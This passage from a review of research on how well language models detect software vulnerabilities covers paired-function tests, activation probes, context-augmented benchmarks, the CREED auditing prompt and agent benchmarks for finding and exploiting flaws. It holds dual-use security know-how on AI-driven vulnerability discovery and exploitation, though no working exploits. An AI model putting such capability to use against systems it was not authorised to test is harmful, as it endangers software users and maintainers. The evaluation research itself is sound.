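On pairs, accuracy equals one half plus half the net score. Grok 4.3, the best of the seven models, would therefore have an accuracy of 61%, Claude Opus 4.8 58% and GPT-5.2 55%. These are only slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

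Cichoń and Dmitruk also ran 61 open models, bringing the total to 68. Of these, 37 had net scores indistinguishable from zero, and 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than independent guesses would. Cichoń and Dmitruk infer that the verdicts depend mainly on the text the two versions share. A model would behave this way if its verdict depended mostly on whether a function is of a dangerous kind and little on whether the danger had been removed.

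Several features of the study could make the models look worse than they are. The labels for half of the 1,000 pairs come from commits, and no one reproduced the flaws. The prompt required a yes or no answer and didn't include the function's callers, so a model might reasonably flag a patched function that still looks unsafe. Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt and did not measure how well people do on the same pairs. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also no longer their makers' newest models.

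A different set-up can also do far better. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a system by Wang and Huang in which several language-model agents first work out what the code is supposed to guarantee. The system got 64% of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right. On a sample of 200, GPT-5.2 got 8% right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 9%.

### A signal that the verdicts miss

If a function's text contained nothing useful about its label, no method could separate the vulnerable version from the patched one. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this with a linear probe. As a language model processes a function, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a fitted weight and adds up the results. Cichoń and Dmitruk fitted the weights on some projects, applied the probe to others, and counted how often the vulnerable version of a function scored higher than the patched one.

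They first had to deal with a shortcut in the paired test itself. Patches usually add code, so the patched version is longer in 87.5% of pairs. Always labeling the shorter version as vulnerable beats every probe without any analysis of the code.

The same imbalance may explain why some of Risse and Böhme's models did worse than a coin flip. UniXcoder, for example, had an accuracy of 41% on VulnPatchPairs. Weissberg and colleagues found that it labels larger and more complex functions "vulnerable" more often, which would tend to make it flag the patched version.

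To remove the effect of length, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the probe ranked a median of 78% of these pairs correctly. A baseline that weighs words by how distinctive they are ranked 64% correctly, and chance is 50%. The written verdicts of six open models scored only 50% to 57% on the same ranking measure, over the full set of pairs. The activations therefore contain information that the models' answers do not reflect.

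This is evidence that low paired scores do not come entirely from missing context. It is consistent with the finding that all 151 real flaws in the hand-checked sample depended on context, because ranking two versions is easier than judging one. In the TensorFlow example, a reader who saw both versions could pick out the one that checks for zero without knowing whether any caller passes zero.

The probe may also have learned to recognize patches more than flaws. On the 125 pairs in which the patch removed code, it ranked only 55% correctly, close to chance. Cichoń and Dmitruk also did not test whether the models use this signal when they write their verdicts. A developer with a single function and no patched version to compare it with would also need a threshold that separates safe scores from unsafe ones, and the study did not measure the probe's accuracy with such a threshold.

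## Tests that supply context or ask for an explanation

Risse and colleagues discuss six possible replacements for function-level classification and see problems with most of them. The smallest change would be to let a model abstain when a function's code is not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. But the code alone was not enough for any of the 151 real flaws in their sample, so a model that followed this rule would abstain almost every time and detect almost nothing.

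Models could also judge something other than a function. Risse and colleagues see no reason to expect that lines, statements or commits would avoid the problem. A file or module contains more of the relevant code, but a warning that a long file is vulnerable gives a security researcher little idea where to look. An inter-procedural slice, which draws on several functions, should in principle contain everything needed to decide whether a certain type of flaw can occur at a certain statement. But someone must first choose the suspicious statement, which is a large part of detection.

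A benchmark could also keep the function as the unit but supply the whole repository as context. Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul all record their patch commits, so researchers could restore each project to its state at the time of the patch. Some context would still be missing, such as the settings on a user's machine. Models could keep using shortcuts instead of the extra code, which would make a high score hard to interpret.

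The last two proposals do not ask for a yes-or-no answer. A model could state the conditions under which a function is vulnerable, for example by writing a small program in which the flaw appears, and someone would then compare those conditions with the real program. That comparison is essential because Risse and colleagues could invent a harmful context for most of the "secure" functions they tried. The strongest option is a test case that triggers the flaw in the real program. It can prove that a flaw exists, but Risse and colleagues note that there is no practical way to be certain that a function has none.

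### Whether more context helps

The simplest way to supply context is to paste it next to the function. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, tried this on PrimeVul, TitanVul and CleanVul, three datasets with relatively clean labels. Half the functions in their tests were vulnerable, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. They trained two small language models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, first on functions alone and then on functions with their callers, callees and global variables. The added context lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points.

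Both models had to fit the function and its context into 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a long function left almost no room for context. The result is therefore weak evidence about newer models, which can take in far more text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues then built CPRVul, a system that selects the context. GPT-4.1 summarises the security role of each caller, callee and global variable and ranks them by relevance. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which the team trained on written explanations of why functions were vulnerable or safe, then judges whether the function is vulnerable, given the highest-ranked items. CPRVul reached an accuracy of 67.8% on PrimeVul, compared with 56.7% for UniXcoder on functions alone. The gains on TitanVul and CleanVul were 10.1 and 6.7 points.

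Context was probably not the main cause of the improvement. Removing the selection step lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.4 points, while removing the training on explanations lowered it by 12.5 to 21.4 points, to about 52% on every dataset. Model size may also have contributed, since Qwen2.5-Coder is more than 200 times the size of UniXcoder.

The gains varied with the type of flaw. Accuracy rose from 52% to 79% on PrimeVul's 48 functions in an access-control category, perhaps because programmers often put permission checks in the caller. Accuracy fell from 69% to 62% on TitanVul's 29 functions involving double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice. These groups are small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

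In *VulContextBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence because they compared the same model with and without context. They checked 307 commits that might have introduced a vulnerability and kept the 111 that did. For each one, they marked the code a reader needs to understand the flaw, including the path by which an attacker reaches it and the declarations it depends on. GPT-5.5 correctly named the flaw in 27.0% of samples when it saw only the lines the commit changed, and in 75.1% when it also saw the marked code.

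The 48-point gain overstates the value of code outside the function. The marked code also includes the function that contains the flaw, and the commit may show only a few lines of that function. The people who marked the code already knew what the flaw was, whereas a developer would have to find the relevant code first.

Li, Jiang and colleagues also had seven models search the repositories themselves. On average, the models opened 73% to 92% of the marked code but cited only 9% to 36% of it as evidence. A model can use code without citing it, so the gap does not prove that the models overlooked the rest. Opening more code did not reliably lead to better verdicts. Kimi K3 opened the most and recognised 56% of the commits as introducing a vulnerability, while GPT-5.5 opened the least and recognised 77%. All 111 commits introduced a vulnerability, so a program that always answered "yes" would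 score 100%, and the test cannot measure false alarms.

### CREED: explaining a flaw instead of labelling a function

Böhme has since developed the idea that a model should state the conditions for a flaw. Junming Liu and Böhme (2026) present a system called CREED in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. (Jing Liu, who co-wrote "Top Score on the Wrong Exam", is a different person.) CREED still gives a language model only one function, but the model lists possible flaws, with the cause of each and the conditions under which an attacker could exploit it.

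A single prompt takes the model through five steps:

1. Identify what the code does, both in its individual operations and as a whole.
2. Infer what the developer assumed when writing each part.
3. Judge whether each assumption is reasonable by normal security standards.
4. Work out the conditions under which it would fail.
5. List the potential vulnerabilities that follow.

One example is the sign-in function of a web application called PolarLearn (CVE-2026-25222). It returns the same error for an unknown email address as for a wrong password. This is standard practice, and the developer presumably assumed that it hides which addresses have accounts. But the function does extra work on the password only if the account exists, so the difference in response time can reveal which addresses have accounts. Of the five tools that Liu and Böhme compared, only CREED found this flaw.

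They score such explanations with two measures:

recall = known flaws correctly explained / all known flaws

overhead = all findings reported / known flaws correctly explained

A finding counts as correct if its cause and conditions agree with the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. This partly solves the problem of missing context, because the model gets credit for naming the right condition without having to know whether the real program meets it. Overhead is the estimated number of findings a person must read for each known flaw, pessimistically assuming that all the remaining findings are wrong.

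For the test, Liu and Böhme collected CVEs disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. They sampled functions that the patches had changed and discarded 10 of the first 60 because the flaw was elsewhere. The remaining 50 come from 45 projects in 10 programming languages. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One baseline was a step-by-step analysis prompt adapted from PrimeVul, and another was a similar prompt with extended thinking switched on. A third, VulTrial, has several agents debate each finding.

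| Method | Flaws explained | Recall | Findings | Overhead | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulTrial | 21 | 0.42 | 69 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 27 | 0.54 | 141 | 5.2 | 27 |
| Extended thinking | 34 | 0.68 | 384 | 11.3 | 26 |
| CREED | 39 | 0.78 | 310 | 7.9 | 33 |

The fifth tool, RepoAudit, explained one flaw, but its checks cover only two of the 50.

CREED's lead over extended thinking is small, at five functions in a sample of 50. In the case most favourable to CREED, it explained every flaw that extended thinking did and five more. Even then, two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. But Liu and Böhme repeated the test with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CREED again had the highest recall.

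The ranking also depends on how many findings a person reads per function. If they read only the first, extended thinking has a recall of 0.54 and CREED 0.46. If they read two, CREED has a recall of 0.68 and extended thinking 0.58.

In the last column, a method gets a pair right if it explains the known flaw in the vulnerable function and does not report it in the patched version. CREED got 33 of 50 pairs right, a far higher share than recent models got when they had to answer yes or no. Most of the difference probably comes from the new scoring and the different functions rather than from CREED's method, since the step-by-step prompt got 27 pairs right. The new scoring is more lenient in one respect, because a method can report any number of other flaws in the patched function and still get the pair right.

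GPT-5.4 matched findings to the known flaws, and people checked every match. Two security researchers also judged 50 random findings without seeing GPT-5.4's results. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with GPT-5.4 on 48. Matching errors are therefore unlikely to have inflated recall much.

A harder problem is that nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a program. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search for inputs that trigger bugs, criticises recall against a fixed list because an agent that finds a different genuine defect gets no credit. For CREED, Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each of the 50 functions by hand. Of these findings, 23 matched the known flaw, 14 described another real vulnerability, and 13 were wrong. Developers had already patched 11 of the 14 other vulnerabilities.

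Ten of the 13 wrong findings correctly described a condition for a flaw, but a caller or a called function prevented the flaw. CREED therefore shows a person what to look for, but that person still has to check the rest of the program for context.

Reviewing CREED's findings could take much more work on ordinary code, because all 50 functions in the test had a known flaw. CREED reported about six findings per function. If it reported as many on harmless functions, and one function in 20 were flawed, a person would have to read about 160 findings for each known flaw explained, instead of eight. Liu and Böhme do not report how many findings CREED produces on a typical mix of functions.

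Liu and Böhme also call some flaws "context-independent", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result of zero out of 151. Their example is a function in PublicCMS that cancels a payment (CVE-2026-2010). It checks that the user belongs to the right website but not that the payment is theirs. They write that any code relying on such an unreasonable assumption is vulnerable. By the strict standard of the 2025 paper, however, the function would be safe if its caller first checked who owns the payment. Liu and Böhme themselves call all of CREED's findings "potential" because whether they are real depends on the surrounding code.

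The two studies also cover different kinds of code. The 2025 sample was mostly C, while 40 of the 50 newer flaws are semantic errors, such as missing permission checks, rather than memory errors. A single function may contain stronger evidence of such flaws, but sometimes even the whole program is not enough to identify them. CREED missed CVE-2026-32761 because recognising it requires knowing the application's rule that users who cannot download a file should not be able to share it.

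### Getting the real program to run the function

To check whether a caller prevents a flaw, one can run the program and try to trigger the flaw. The program first has to execute the function, and getting it to do so can be difficult. For example, the web server nginx has a feature, off by default, that inserts content into web pages. To test it, someone must change the configuration, create a suitable page, start the server and request that page.

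In *Scaling Security Testing by Addressing the Reachability Gap*, Sapia and Böhme (2026) had a GPT-4 agent do this kind of work. They chose the five most complex eligible functions in each of five programs and gave the agent a budget of $10 per function. It reached 14 of the 25. For 10 of those, supplying an input wasn't enough, and the agent had to, for example, edit a configuration file or start another service. It did well on nginx but reached only one function each in a video-call server and a Linux file-system driver.

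In a second experiment, Sapia and Böhme combined the agent with fuzzing. The agent reached about 75% of 80 selected functions in four programs. They then chose by hand where in each run the fuzzing should begin, so the process was not fully automatic. Fuzzing from those points covered more code than existing hand-written test set-ups in three of the four programs. It also found a new flaw in dnsmasq, a widely used network program, which the maintainers confirmed and patched (CVE-2025-54318).

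Triggering a flaw proves that the necessary context exists. But the agent may fail to reach a function that is reachable, so this method cannot show that code is safe.

### How AI agents do on whole programs

Newer benchmarks give an agent a complete program and check the outcome by running it. In *CyberGym* (2025), agents had to reproduce known flaws, mostly memory errors in C and C++, and the best agent reproduced 22.0% of them. The work also uncovered 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), extends the task from discovery to repair.

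For *CWE-bench* (2026), Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues planted flaws in real open-source projects to create 250 tasks in eight languages. The agent receives the repository and a description of the likely threats, but isn't told the type, location or number of flaws. It has one hour and no internet access. Its repair passes only if it blocks the attacks the researchers prepared and the program still passes its normal tests.

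Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts and solving 79.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of attempts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57.6%, at an average cost of $0.04 per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Twenty of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

Calling everything vulnerable and memorising answers both inflate function-level scores. Here, an agent that calls everything vulnerable scores zero because it repairs nothing. Memorised fixes are also an unlikely explanation for the scores, because the flaws are new and Opus 5.5 did almost equally well on 100 public tasks (67.2%) and 150 unpublished ones (67.0%). However, the score does not measure false alarms, because every repository contains a flaw and an agent loses nothing by changing harmless code if the program still works.

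Agents do less well on some tests without planted flaws. In FrontierCyber, the security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Success may require finding a new vulnerability or exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none at the highest level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones.

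OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that test measures whether a model can exploit known flaws, not whether it can find them. The two skills do not always go together. In July 2026, SecurityWeek reported that, in Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 5 came close to the company's strongest model, Mythos 5, at identifying vulnerabilities but was well behind at exploiting them.

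Flaws that maintainers have confirmed are harder to dispute than benchmark scores. *MobileCybench* (2026) provides 495 automatic checks for 13 Android apps. Each check detects a breach of a security rule, so it can catch flaws that nobody knew about when it was written. Building and running the benchmark uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, and maintainers have confirmed most of them. In *SWE-Test*, five agent set-ups ran for 12 hours and found 13 confirmed bugs in six programs. These counts show that agents find real flaws, but not what share of the existing flaws they find.

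### What these results imply about low function-level scores

The whole-program results make it hard to argue that models with low function-level scores can't find vulnerabilities. An agent with a repository can look up what calls a function, run the program and try again when an idea fails. A model that must answer yes or no about a single function can do none of this, so its low score may reflect the test more than what the model could do in practice.

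It is less clear how much of the difference comes from context. The whole-program tests mostly used newer models and different flaws, and the agents had tools and time as well as more code. *MobileCybench* hints that being able to run a program matters too. Some agents had an app's source code, while others had only the compiled app, with its code deliberately made hard to read. The agents with source code triggered the checks only slightly more often, at a rate of 32.8% compared with 28.8%.

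The best way to separate these effects would be to test one model on the same flawed and patched functions under three conditions: the function alone, the function with its repository, and the repository with tools for running the program. The comparison of GPT-5.5 with and without context in *VulContextBench* comes closest, but it included no harmless commits. A model that finds flaws well in a repository may still be poor at recognising safe code, which is half of what the paired test measures.
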